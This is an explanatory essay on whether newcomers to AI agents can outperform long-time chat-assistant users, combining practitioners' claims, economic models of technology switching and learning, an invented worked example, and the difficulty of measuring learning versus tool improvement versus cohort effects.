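# Skill, workflow and productivity in the move from AI chat to AI agents

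## Chat assistants, agents and the question of who gains more

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code and other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. Most people first used them as chat assistants, above all ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. For about the next two years, using AI at work meant typing a question and doing something with the reply. Programmers also had autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code as they type. Early in 2025 they began to get agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves by reading files, running commands and making changes. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, first released in April 2025. Lawyers, recruiters and salespeople now use agents too.

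It is unclear how much practice with AI chat helps people use agents. By the end of 2026, someone who started using ChatGPT at the end of 2022 has four years' experience with chat, while someone who started directly with an agent in spring 2026 has only a few months' experience with any AI tool. It is not obvious which of them now gets more done.

### One job, three tools

A bookkeeper might have two spreadsheets, one listing the 400 invoices that a firm sent out in March and the other, exported from the bank, listing the payments that came in. The job is to match them and explain whatever is left over.

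A chat assistant is an AI system that answers a person's questions and leaves the person to carry out each step. The bookkeeper describes the two files and asks how to match them, and the assistant replies with a lookup formula. The bookkeeper pastes it into the sheet, where it fails on every row because the bank's export stores invoice numbers as text. The bookkeeper copies the error message into the chat and pastes in the corrected formula, which matches 360 rows. The bookkeeper then copies a few of the remaining 40 rows into the chat, reads a guess that the bank deducted its fees from some payments, and goes to check. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described this arrangement in Sana's podcast interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*: "the AI tells you something, you do it in the world".

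An interactive agent works alongside the person, who can watch and redirect it. The bookkeeper points it to the folder and types the request once. The agent opens both files, writes a short program, runs it, hits the same text-number error, fixes it and reruns the program. The bookkeeper steps in only when the agent, working through the 40 leftovers, starts to mark two equal payments from one customer as a duplicate. The bookkeeper explains that the customer pays in instalments, and the agent carries on.

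An autonomous agent takes a task and returns when it has finished, so the bookkeeper has to put the fact about instalments in the brief at the start, along with the location of the files, the allowance for bank fees and an instruction not to change the originals. While the agent works, the bookkeeper can take a break or start a second agent on April. The agent returns a finished sheet, and if the brief left out the instalments, the mistake is somewhere in its 400 rows.

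| Step | Chat assistant | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the formula or program | Assistant | Agent | Agent |
| Running it and dealing with errors | Bookkeeper, with the assistant's advice | Agent | Agent |
| Preventing or catching the instalment mistake | Bookkeeper, row by row | Bookkeeper, while watching | Bookkeeper, in the brief or the final check |
| Where the bookkeeper's time goes | Copying, pasting, running | Watching and correcting | Writing the brief, then checking |

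Real products don't fit these three definitions neatly, because the definitions describe ways of working, and a person can open an agent and still ask it for one small step at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage, found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex triggered an outside tool, such as a web browser or a program, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. So ChatGPT sometimes acts, and much Codex use is plain conversation.

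The autonomous way of working is recent because it depends on how long a task the AI can complete alone. Mollick told Sana that the length of computing tasks AI could handle had grown from twenty or thirty minutes to between four and six hours in about a year. By June 2026, Mollick was writing in *The twilight of the chatbots* that valuable work increasingly consists of assigning jobs to agents, and advising people who use agents to think of themselves as managers.

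### Four terms

The *productivity effect* of a tool is the change it causes in output per hour or in time per task. These two measures can give very different numbers for the same improvement. Suppose the reconciliation takes 60 minutes by hand, 40 with a chat assistant and 15 with an agent. The chat assistant cuts time per task by a third and raises output per hour by half, while the agent cuts time per task by three quarters and quadruples output per hour. If the bookkeeper spends all 15 minutes checking, they can finish at most four reconciliations an hour, however many agents are running.

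*Tenure* is the time since a person began using a given tool, and it is distinct from career experience. A person has a separate tenure for each tool, and nobody's tenure on Codex or Claude Code began before 2025.

*Transfer* is how much the skill gained on an old tool helps or hinders work with a new one. Years of chat may have taught the bookkeeper to state column names and formats in advance, which will improve any brief. They may also have taught the bookkeeper to ask for one formula at a time and inspect it, a habit that loses most of the benefit of an agent. Knowing that a certain customer pays in instalments is unrelated to AI and remains as useful as ever.

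*Workflow maturity* is how far a person or firm has reorganised work around a tool. A bookkeeper who types everything afresh each month has a less mature workflow than one who reuses a saved brief, processes March and April in parallel, and builds in a check that the final sheet matches the bank balance. A firm can give a new employee the saved brief and the check on their first day, so someone with almost no tenure can have a mature workflow.

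### The claim, taken apart

The claim at issue is that people who recently took up agents may now outperform people who began early with chat assistants. It rests on three propositions, and then draws a conclusion:

1. Results depend on the user as well as on the model. If this is false, two people with the same agent and the same job will do about equally well, and it makes no difference when either of them started.
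2. Skill with chat carries over only partly to agents, or hinders.
3. People learn to direct agents fast, in weeks or months and not years.
4. So a recent adopter of agents can outperform an early chat user.

Fast learning helps veteran chat users as much as newcomers, so it doesn't by itself put newcomers ahead. If both learn to use agents at the same speed and chat experience is worth even a little, a veteran who switches on the same day starts slightly ahead, and the gap closes without ever reversing. The newcomer gets ahead only if the veteran has not switched or switched later, the veteran's old habits do real damage, or the newcomer joined a firm with a better workflow.

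The claim can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that agent users outperform people who still only chat. This could be true simply because agents are better tools, so it would not be evidence about learning. The strong reading is that newcomers to agents outperform veterans who also use agents. Both groups then have the same tool, so the difference has to come from the people or from how they have organised their work.

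The weak reading applies to most chat users, since few had moved to agents by the middle of 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the individual account holders active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before 11 June had used Codex. Among users with business accounts, the share was 17.3%, up from just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*. These shares are already out of date. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users at the start of June, in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August its coding and work agents had about 20 million users, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

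No published study appears to have directly compared recent agent adopters with early chat users on the same tasks. There is evidence on the separate propositions, along with many confident statements from people with a commercial interest.

### Who argues for newcomers

Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which sells document storage and AI tools to businesses, argues for the weak reading in Box's *Why AI agent adopters will leave chat users behind*. He says people using chat can work only as fast as they can type and read, which limits their gains to "double-digit" percentages, while someone running many agents in parallel can multiply their output. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the checking, which limited output in the bookkeeper's case to four jobs an hour. Box also cites a survey in which companies reporting gains above 25% were more likely to use advanced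 agents, but good management might well explain both the larger gains and the purchase of newer tools.

Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, had made a bolder version of the argument much earlier. In *Revenge of the junior developer*, Yegge (2025) estimated that chat makes a programmer about five times as productive as coding by hand, and that agents multiply productivity by about five again. Yegge gave no measurements for either figure, and the essay appeared on the blog of Sourcegraph, a maker of coding tools. More usefully, Yegge reported that junior developers were taking up AI eagerly and learning it quickly while senior ones struggled. But the essay also implies that programmers don't start from scratch with agents. Breaking a large job into pieces, a skill they had picked up from chat, mattered even more with agents because it is so easy to hand an agent too much.

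Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, provides the clearest support for the strong reading. In a December 2025 post, which the forum essay *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reproduces, Cherny described looking for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory. Cherny started the traditional way, with a profiling tool and a manual search. A colleague instead asked Claude to capture the contents of memory and look for objects that should not be there, and Claude found the fault and submitted a fix at the first attempt. Cherny wrote that newer colleagues, even new graduates, often use the model best because they lack "legacy memories formed when using old models".

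This anecdote comes from an interested party and concerns colleagues who had all got through Anthropic's hiring process. Taken at face value, though, it illustrates a specific kind of harmful transfer, in which an out-of-date belief about what the AI could do held Cherny back. Cherny reckoned that such beliefs need revising every month or two. A newcomer's advantage ought therefore to wear off quickly, since anyone who learned the limits of the December model would have outdated beliefs by March.

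Cherny's new graduates and Yegge's juniors are also difficult to interpret because they are new to the profession but not necessarily new to AI. Yegge says the juniors were all using chat already, and someone who graduated in 2025 could have had ChatGPT for most of their degree. Many of them are therefore early chat users under the definition of tenure given above. If they do well with agents, that might be evidence that chat experience transfers well and that long habits of coding by hand get in the way. Neither Cherny nor Yegge separates these two possible effects.

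Others think the change of tool levels the field without favouring anyone. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview published in October 2025 that autocomplete was still the most useful form of AI for coding. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and he blamed a lack of skill for his failure to get perhaps ten times more done. This is a direct statement of the first proposition, that results depend on the user. Jorge Manrubia, a programmer at the software company 37signals, answered in *Back to the starting line* (2025) that nobody was behind, since agents had put everyone back at the start together. Manrubia had been impressed by ChatGPT in 2022, first tried an agent in 2025, and still felt able to use only a fraction of its power.

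In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Mollick wrote that directing an agent requires setting goals, supplying context, dividing up work and giving feedback, and he called these skills teachable. Competent managers have used them for years, so on this account the person best placed to start late may be someone with long work experience who has hardly used chat assistants.

### The case for a lasting early lead

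The rival view is that early users' lead grows, because what they have learned helps them learn the next thing sooner. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told the news site Axios that people get better results from Claude, the company's AI model, the longer they have used it, though Anthropic's researchers allow that more capable people may simply have signed up first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) concluded that people already doing valuable work with AI may pull further ahead. To explain how, one of its writers described using AI first as a search engine, then as a researcher, then to test ideas and build prototypes, and, after six months, finding new uses every week.

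An advantage that grows with tenure doesn't necessarily compound, however. It can grow more slowly each month and level off, so that latecomers eventually almost catch up. McCrory's evidence also concerns people who stayed with Claude, whereas the dispute here is about what happens to an advantage when people switch to a different kind of tool.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of its business customers that use AI most heavily with those in the middle of the range. In January 2026 the heavy users generated 2.6 times as many tokens (the small units of text in which AI models read and write) per active user, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. OpenAI ranks its customers afresh each month, so the top tenth in June may include firms that weren't in it in January, such as one that arrived in April and went straight to agents. The rising ratio therefore may not mean that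 the early heavy users extended their lead. Agents also use far more tokens than chat does, so the ratio would widen for that reason alone if heavy users were the ones moving to agents. OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

Levie, oddly, belongs in this camp too, since he expects compounding returns for whoever reaches agents first. The two positions are consistent if a head start in chat is worth little and a head start in agents is worth a lot. The Boston Consulting Group's *The Second Mover Advantage* takes nearly the opposite view of firms, arguing that executives who invested early paid a steep premium for technology that was not ready. But a consultancy urging its clients to invest now has an incentive to tell latecomers that their timing is good. The business writer Charlene Li is the most emphatic about the early lead. In *2026*, Li predicted that by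 the end of the year the gap between companies creating value with AI and those still running pilots would be insurmountable. Li's example, though, is two companies in the same industry, with the same resources, that started with AI at roughly the same time and drew apart over eighteen months.

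## How a later starter can overtake an earlier one

In the 1990s, economists explained how someone who is worse with an old technology can end up ahead of someone who is better with it. They were thinking mostly of factories and countries, but the reasoning applies to anyone deciding when to give up a familiar tool. The central model, from Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), describes one worker who improves with a tool by using it and can switch to a better one.

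### What the worker learns and what an upgrade costs

Every tool in the model has a best setting, which the worker does not know. For the bookkeeper reconciling invoices, it might be how much of the job to hand over in one request, since handing over too little wastes time and too much causes mistakes. The best setting also varies unpredictably from job to job. After each job, the worker figures out what the right setting would have been and adjusts the next guess. Output falls with the square of the error in the guess, so early corrections raise it most. Because of this variation, even endless practice can raise output only to a ceiling, and after that only a better tool can raise it.

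Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, wrote the model in a compact form. With simpler letters, expected output is

gⁿ × (m − v)

where n is the grade of the tool, g is the factor by which each grade improves on the last, v is the worker's remaining uncertainty about the best setting, and m is what a worker with no uncertainty left would produce on the lowest grade. Practice pushes v towards zero.

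Moving up a grade costs no money. It multiplies output by g, but the new tool has a different best setting, and the worker's uncertainty changes from v to a × v + u. The u is added for experts and beginners alike. The factor a governs transfer, so the gap in uncertainty between two workers after the switch is a times the gap before it. According to Jovanovic and Nyarko, a bigger leap causes a bigger loss of expertise, so a worker can lose more than one grade's worth at once.

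A worker who cares only about today's output compares m − v with g × (m − a × v − u) and picks the larger. Suppose u is so large that even a complete master of the old tool would produce less on the day after switching. Whether beginners would also stay put then depends on a × g. An extra unit of certainty adds 1 to output on the old tool and a × g on the new one. If a × g is below 1, knowledge is worth more where it is, and the most skilled workers give up the most by leaving. Karp and Lee lay out the four possible combinations, which come to this:

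| | Skill is worth less after the move (a × g below 1) | Skill is worth more after the move (a × g above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A master would lose output at first | Beginners move and experts stay, so overtaking is possible | Nobody moves |
| A master would gain output at once | Everybody moves, every time | Experts move first, and beginners wait until they are good enough |

Two invented workers can illustrate the top left cell, under settings from one of Karp and Lee's simulations (g = 1.5, a = 0.5, u = 0.25 and m = 0.7). The expert has v = 0.02 and produces 0.68. Switching would lower that to 1.5 × (0.7 − 0.26), or 0.66, so the expert stays and will never produce more than 0.70. The beginner has v = 0.40 and produces 0.30. Switching raises that to 1.5 × (0.7 − 0.45), or about 0.38, so the beginner moves. A period of practice cuts the beginner's uncertainty to 0.18, which makes it worth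 moving up again, and output reaches 0.81 in the second period and 1.25 in the third. The beginner never gets much more than half of what any one tool could give, but overtakes the expert by moving to better tools while the expert keeps the same one.

In this model, the beginner overtakes the expert only because the expert keeps using the old workflow. An expert who switched on the same day as the beginner would produce 0.66, then 0.86, then 1.26, and would stay ahead each time, though by a shrinking margin.

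### Why impatience matters

That decision looks foolish in the example, because giving up 0.02 of output in the first period would have raised the expert's output in the second from 0.68 to 0.86. The expert makes it only because workers in the published model don't look beyond the current period.

Karp and Lee let the decision-maker care about the future. They proved that overtaking can still happen when people put a little weight on later periods, but never happens when they put enough weight on them. Any concern for the future also widens the range of skill levels at which moving is worthwhile. Jovanovic and Nyarko had reached the main results themselves in a 1994 working paper, so the two pairs do not disagree about the mathematics. How patient real people are remains an open question. Karp and Lee noted, as something of a paradox, that overtaking is more likely in poor countries with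 inefficient financial markets, because high interest rates make everyone there impatient. A bookkeeper whose accounts are due on Friday has a similar reason to be impatient, and may have it again at the end of every month.

Whether impatience justifies staying with an old tool depends on how long the new one takes to learn. A sensible person might decline a tool that takes five years to learn well, but hardly anyone is so impatient that it makes sense to decline one that takes three weeks. If agents are quick to learn, a newcomer can therefore overtake a veteran who stays with chat, and impatience is no longer a rational reason for the veteran to stay. Veterans who still do not switch must have some other reason, such as not knowing what agents can do or having an employer who has not bought them.

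People learn from colleagues as well as from practice. Karp and Lee point out that what a word-processor user learns is more useful to someone with a typewriter than to someone with pen and paper. By the same reasoning, a chat veteran should get more from a colleague's advice about agents than someone who has never used AI would. But the advice has to come while the colleague's way of working is still close enough to the veteran's own for the veteran to understand it. Once the colleague is too far ahead, the advice no longer helps, and the veteran has no more reason to switch to agents than before.

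### Skills tied to a vintage, dips, and leapfrogging countries

Jovanovic and Nyarko modelled a single worker. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) had already modelled a whole economy in which each generation, or vintage, of technology needs its own skills. Workers in the model spread across old and new vintages, and the use of a technology peaks some time after it appears. Some young workers choose to learn an old technology because experienced workers use it and the two groups need each other. When technology advances faster, skills shift towards newer vintages.

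*Experience vs. obsolescence* (Kredler, 2014) extended this to workers who live through several vintages of technology. Their wages rise as they gain skill, face downward pressure as each vintage ages, and fall sharply when they switch. The return to experience is highest in young vintages, where skill is scarcest and people learn fastest. If agents are a young vintage, a year with an agent in 2026 should be worth more than a fourth year with chat, whatever the person's earlier experience.

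Parente (1994), in *Technology Adoption, Learning-by-Doing, and Economic Growth*, studied the dip. Firms in the model choose which technologies to adopt and when, and build up expertise in between. As Pavlova (2001) restates the mechanism in *Adjustment Costs, Learning-by-Doing, and Technology Adoption under Uncertainty*, output is the quality of the technology multiplied by the firm's expertise, and each adoption destroys some expertise, with a bigger jump destroying more. Firms do best to keep a technology until their expertise reaches a certain level and then switch. Parente's firms thus match the bottom right cell of the table, waiting until they are good at the old technology before they move, partly because expertise softens the drop.

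Pavlova cites evidence of the dip in data from individual plants, where productivity typically drops after a burst of investment and then gradually rises above its old level. The OECD paper *Technology Upgrading with Learning Cost* suggests the same mechanism may explain why American companies gained so little from their heavy spending on computers in the 1980s. Both sources concern whole plants or economies, and a company's losses from reorganising may not resemble one person's losses from changing tools.

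*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how a poorer country can overtake a richer one. In the eighteenth century the Dutch led in shipping, banking and trading, and took little interest in cotton spinning, which the poorer English took up. Dutch output per head was about 50% higher than Britain's in 1700, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon attribute this to wages. A new technique is unproductive at first, so a rich country with high wages can't use it profitably. A poorer country can, because its lower wages make the technique cheaper to try, and it then gets the practice.

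In the model of Brezis and colleagues, a later starter can overtake an earlier one only if four conditions hold. The wage gap must be large, the new technology must at first look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one, and the new technology must eventually prove much better. The model also assumes that what one firm learns spreads to the rest of its country, so no firm gains by going first. An employee whose colleagues freely share their saved instructions has a similar reason to wait and let others make the mistakes.

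Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Stepping Stone Mobility* (1996), published the same year as their overtaking model, describes the opposite situation. Skill gained in one occupation partly carries over to the next one up, which prompts people to move. The best training grounds are activities in which mistakes do little harm. Chat could well be one, since a bad answer in a chat window has no effect until somebody pastes it somewhere. In these models, experience can hold people back or push them on, depending on how much carries over and how much better the next tool is.

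### Chat and agents, with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers. Let a person's output be 1 + G × s, where 1 is their output without AI, G is the gain from using the tool with full skill, and s is their skill with it, from 0 to 1. For chat, G = 0.3. A veteran who has used chat for years has s = 1 with it, and so an output of 1.30. For the agent, G = 1, so a fully skilled user doubles their output.

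A newcomer who has never used AI starts on the agent with s = 0.2 and learns along the curve s = 1 − 0.8e^(−t/3), with t in months. The curve has the same shape as the one in Parente's model. Each month, the newcomer closes about 28% of the remaining distance to full skill. The newcomer begins at 1.20, behind the veteran, and passes 1.30 after about 12 days.

So far this compares an agent with a chat assistant, which is the weak reading of the claim. The veteran can also switch to an agent. If nothing carries over from chat, the veteran's output drops from 1.30 to 1.20, the same level the newcomer reached by rising from 1.00. The veteran experiences the agent as a setback, while the newcomer experiences it as a gain of a fifth, so the veteran might well go back to chat after a bad first week.

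Avoiding the switch would be a mistake for the veteran. The veteran loses less than half a working day's output in total before getting back to 1.30, and has made up that loss by day 25.

Now suppose that chat does help, and the veteran starts on the agent with s = 0.5. Output rises at once from 1.30 to 1.50, with no dip. The veteran's head start over the newcomer is 0.3 in skill, which adds 0.30 to output on the agent, the same amount that all the veteran's chat skill added on chat. Less than half of that skill has carried over, but the agent's gain is more than three times that of chat, so a × g is 1, the borderline value.

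The table follows these people for a year and adds two more veterans, whose troubles come from habit.

| Output | Start | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran who stays with chat | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Newcomer, on the agent from the start | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Veteran with transfer, switching at the start | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.82 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
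| Veteran with transfer, switching after 3 months | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Veteran with harmful habits (s = 0 at first), switching at the start | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Veteran with transfer who never gets beyond s = 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.60 |

### What puts the newcomer ahead

The veteran with transfer who switches on the first day stays ahead of the newcomer throughout. The newcomer needs about 1.4 months to reach s = 0.5, the level at which the veteran would begin, so a veteran who waits longer than that starts behind and stays behind, though the difference is hard to see after a few more months. A veteran who waits three months trails by 0.21 on the day of switching and by 0.01 at the end of the year.

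The 1.4-month figure depends on how fast people learn. If everyone learned four times more slowly, chat experience would make up for 5.6 months of delay. Learning would have to be more than eight times slower than in the example for a veteran to wait a year and still start level with the newcomer. How quickly people actually learn has to be measured, but by the end of 2026 many chat users had put off agents for a year or more. Delays that long use up the head start unless agents take a very long time to learn or chat skill carries over almost completely.

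When both start on the same day, the newcomer can get ahead only if the veteran's old habits do damage, and the last two rows show two kinds of damage. A veteran whose chat habits cancel out even the ordinary beginner's skill starts at 1.00 and takes about a month to get back to 1.30. The newcomer is ahead throughout, but by less and less. A veteran who keeps using the agent like a chat window starts well ahead but then stops improving, and the newcomer passes this veteran after about 1.7 months. In this example, only a bad habit that never goes away produces a permanent reversal between two people with the same tool. In practice, such a habit would be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability.

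The agent also has to be better than chat by a good margin. If its full gain were 0.4 instead of 1, the newcomer would need three and a half months to pass the chat veteran. If it were below 0.3, the newcomer would never pass them. The margin varies with the job, and chat may be as good as any other tool for a task that consists mainly of talking something through.

The example assumes that everyone is equally good at the work itself, which favors the newcomer. If the veteran is instead 20% more productive at bookkeeping, with or without AI, the newcomer takes 1.8 months rather than 12 days to pass a veteran who stays with chat. A veteran whose chat skills transfer to agents, and who switches within about the first four months, is ahead again from the day of switching. One who waits longer starts behind but still comes out ahead in the long run, because the same agent multiplies a higher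 base productivity. Most early chat users with long careers probably have some such advantage.

The example also assumes that the agent stays the same, while real agents change every few months. Each release is a small upgrade in Jovanovic and Nyarko's sense, in which some old knowledge carries over and some goes out of date. Frequent releases keep making part of what early agent users have learned obsolete, which helps late starters, whether they are veterans or newcomers.

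### Evidence that old habits block better methods

A touch typist on a keyboard with the letters rearranged makes mistakes that a beginner would not. Psychologists call this negative transfer. Cherny's story about the memory leak seems to be an example, since he held a confident but outdated belief about what the AI could not do. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, knowing more about the old tool can never hurt, because the worker always knows how uncertain to be and gives old knowledge no more weight on a new tool than it deserves. Experience can therefore be a handicap from the first day only if people trust it too much.

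Research on ordinary software has much better evidence of delay than of this kind of harm. Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues, in *Dips and Ceilings*, start from earlier findings that few people ever switch from a program's slower methods to the shortcuts its designers built in for experts. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* describes researchers' long-running concern about experts whose performance levels off well below the best they could reach. Applied researchers called this "the paradox of the active user" and blamed system design, while others blamed training.

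That paper also distinguishes a plateau, which a person can leave, from an asymptote, which is a limit. The chat veteran at 1.30 has reached an asymptote, so more practice with chat won't help. The veteran stuck at s = 0.6 on the agent is on a plateau, and better instruction might help a lot.

People also have to find out for themselves which method is faster. Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2014) studied how users adapt when an interface changes, for instance between typed commands and drop-down menus. They assume that users judge an interface by trial and error, and that prior experience determines how long they take to learn it. A person who tried an agent early in 2025, saw it do the task badly and went back to chat judged it fairly on the evidence. But the agent has improved since, and someone who has stopped using it gets no new evidence. A newcomer who first tries one in late 2026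 judges the improved agent without that earlier bad experience.

The dip occurs in individuals as well as in factories. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* reanalyses two classic studies of people practising a skill and finds periods when performance gets worse as someone tries a new method, then jumps above the level that steady practice would have produced. A veteran who looks slow in the first weeks with an agent may be in one of these dips, and anyone who tested them then would mistake a sign of progress for a sign of harmful habits.

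These findings apply only partly to agents. Most of them compare two ways of doing the same task, where the person does the work either way and the faster method saves a few seconds at a time. An agent takes over whole stretches of a job, so the benefit of switching is larger and much easier to notice, which should make delay less common than it is with keyboard shortcuts. However, giving an agent access to the accounts requires trust, which using a shortcut does not. Depending on the office, wanting to check every formula may be a bad habit or a sound precaution.

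Harm from chat habits is also likely to fade faster than harm from a typist's habits. Typists have to retrain their fingers, which takes a long time, but asking for one formula at a time is a choice that a colleague with a good saved brief could change in an afternoon. Until somebody compares the two groups directly, delay is a much better supported reason than chat habits for why a veteran could fall behind, and it is also easier to fix.

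## How to measure the effect of changing tools

Comparing experienced users with newcomers is hard because the two groups differ in more than practice. Someone who has used an agent for a year has had more practice than a beginner, but also started when agents were worse and was keen enough to start early. If that person now does better than the beginner, any of these differences could be the reason.

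### One gap, several explanations

Suppose that a bookkeeper's score on a standard reconciliation, out of 100, follows a simple formula, leaving out a constant:

outcome = a × tenure + p × date + c × start date

Time is in years. The learning effect, a, is the number of points that a year of practice adds. (This a is unrelated to the a in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model.) Model improvement, p, is the number of points that a year of improvement in the tools adds for everyone. The cohort effect, c, is the difference in points between people who started a year apart, and it is negative if early adopters are the stronger group.

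Tenure, however, is just the date minus the start date, so nobody can change one of the three while holding the other two still. Ordinary usage records allow these comparisons:

- On a single day, people with a year more tenure also started a year earlier, so the gap between them and the others is a − c.
- Over a year, one group of users gains a year's practice and also gets a year's better tools, so its score changes by a + p.
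- Beginners in one December and beginners in the next have no practice, and their scores differ by p + c.

The comparison of beginners is not independent evidence, because its result always equals the one-group figure minus the single-day figure. That leaves two equations for three unknowns.

Say that new agent users averaged 68 in December 2025. A year later the same people average 74, while that month's new users average 70. The experienced users are 4 points ahead of the beginners, and at least three stories fit:

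| Story | a (practice) | p (better tools) | c (later start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learning | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All early-adopter quality | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Later starters are stronger | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Each row reproduces all three averages exactly, but a manager should act very differently depending on which one is true. If the gap comes entirely from learning, setting aside time for practice will help. If it comes entirely from the quality of the early adopters, practice won't help, and the firm should look for the sort of person who signs up early. If later starters are stronger, this year's beginners will reach 76 after their first year, compared with 74 for the early adopters after theirs. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude.

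Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Researchers who study populations call this the age-period-cohort problem. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that a researcher can add any amount to the slopes for age and cohort, subtract the same amount from the slope for period, and fit the data exactly as well. The rows of the table differ in just this way. Economists have the same problem when they study a policy or tool that everyone eventually adopts. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves that in this case a researcher can add any straight line to the estimated effect over time without making the fit worse.

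Only the straight-line parts of these effects are impossible to separate. As *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains, data can identify curves and bends without further assumptions. If every group of users improves quickly for six weeks and then slows down, whatever month it started in, the slowdown comes from practice. Usage records could therefore show that learning slows after six weeks, but not whether it then stops or continues at a slow, steady rate.

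You can learn very little about what any one person has learned from a chart of average use by month. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed logs from Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found strong changes over time in how people as a whole used these tools. But individual users changed comparatively little, and most of the trend came from new users who behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. In the formula, a + p was close to zero. Strictly, this could mean that practice and better tools cancelled out, though that would be quite a coincidence. The study measured behaviour and not skill, so it doesn't show that practice is useless.

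### Ways to break the tie

A researcher can find out which explanation is right by designing the study so that one of the three numbers is zero. Keeping the model unchanged makes p zero. Suppose the bookkeepers in the example had used an unchanged agent all year. The first group would have gained 4 points if the all-learning story is right, none if the early-adopter story is right, and 6 if later starters are stronger.

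A company can change a coding agent without changing the model's name, by changing its harness. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the harness as the software around the model that controls its information, its tools and whether it keeps going. Results also vary when everything is fixed. The same study had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays, with identical data, instructions and budgets. When it scored the results on flights from another year, the advantage of a larger model was less than half the typical spread between identical runs. A person who beats a colleague on a single task may therefore have had a luckier run.

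Assigning start dates by lottery removes the part of the cohort effect, c, that comes from who chooses to start early. A firm that can afford agent licences for only half of its bookkeepers this quarter could draw names, and the early group would then be no keener or more technical than the late one. The 4-point gap on a single day would be evidence of the effect of practice. But someone who learned on a weak model may still hold outdated beliefs about what AI can do, as Cherny did with the memory leak, and a lottery doesn't correct those beliefs.

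Without an experiment, a researcher can look for a stretch of weeks in which the tool did not change. Beginners from the start and the end of that stretch used the same product, so any difference between them is a cohort effect. Such stretches are short, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's claim that nothing changed.

Release dates can help separate the effect of a new model from the effect of practice, because a new model reaches everyone at once while practice builds up gradually. A sudden jump among established users points to the model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used this test on a platform where people practise for rated competitions. Users who had joined before AI tools were common did not move towards AI-style practice habits when new tools came out. The study therefore attributed later joiners' different habits to a change in who was joining, and ruled out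 a general drift.

### What each design isolates

Researchers have five main designs for measuring the effect of changing tools. People learn during all five, and what they learn under one condition can carry over to another.

| Design | What it isolates | How carried-over skill spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks: each person does some with the tool and some without | The effect of having the tool, at the person's present level of skill | Lessons from one set of tasks help with the other and blur the difference |
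| Randomise people: each person gets one tool throughout | The difference between tools or models | People arrive with habits from outside the study |
| Randomise start dates | Practice, without the keenness of early adopters | Early starters teach the colleagues who are still waiting |
| Switch each person back and forth | The difference between tools for the same person | Habits from one tool follow the person to the other |
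| Match adopters with similar non-adopters, before and after | The whole change that follows adoption, among people who chose to adopt | Skill from earlier tools counts as part of the new tool's effect |

Randomising tasks needs few people, because everyone serves as their own comparison. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used this design with 57 software developers, until many held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Its proposed alternatives include giving everyone fixed tasks, running shorter and more intensive trials, and randomising people instead of tasks. METR warns that randomising people has less power to detect an effect and makes it harder to recruit a representative group, since half of the participants must give up AI entirely. Randomising tasks also can't show the effect of tenure unless the trial runs long enough for people to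 improve.

Randomly assigning people to models can separate the effect of better models from the effects of practice and early adoption. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, a result that was barely statistically significant. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the quality of people's work with AI stayed flat from one generation to the next. Merali infers that users limit what they get out of a model, which would support the proposition that results depend on the user. But the participants had only a chat interface with limited access to tools, so the 8% measures the effect of better chat assistants, not of moving to agents.

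Testing each person under every condition removes the differences between people from the comparison, but then the order of the conditions matters. In the data behind *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people always answered questions alone first and with AI second, so practice could have been mistaken for a gain from AI, or tiredness for a loss. A separate analysis that allowed for the effect of the later phase gave similar results, with a slight drop that suggested fatigue.

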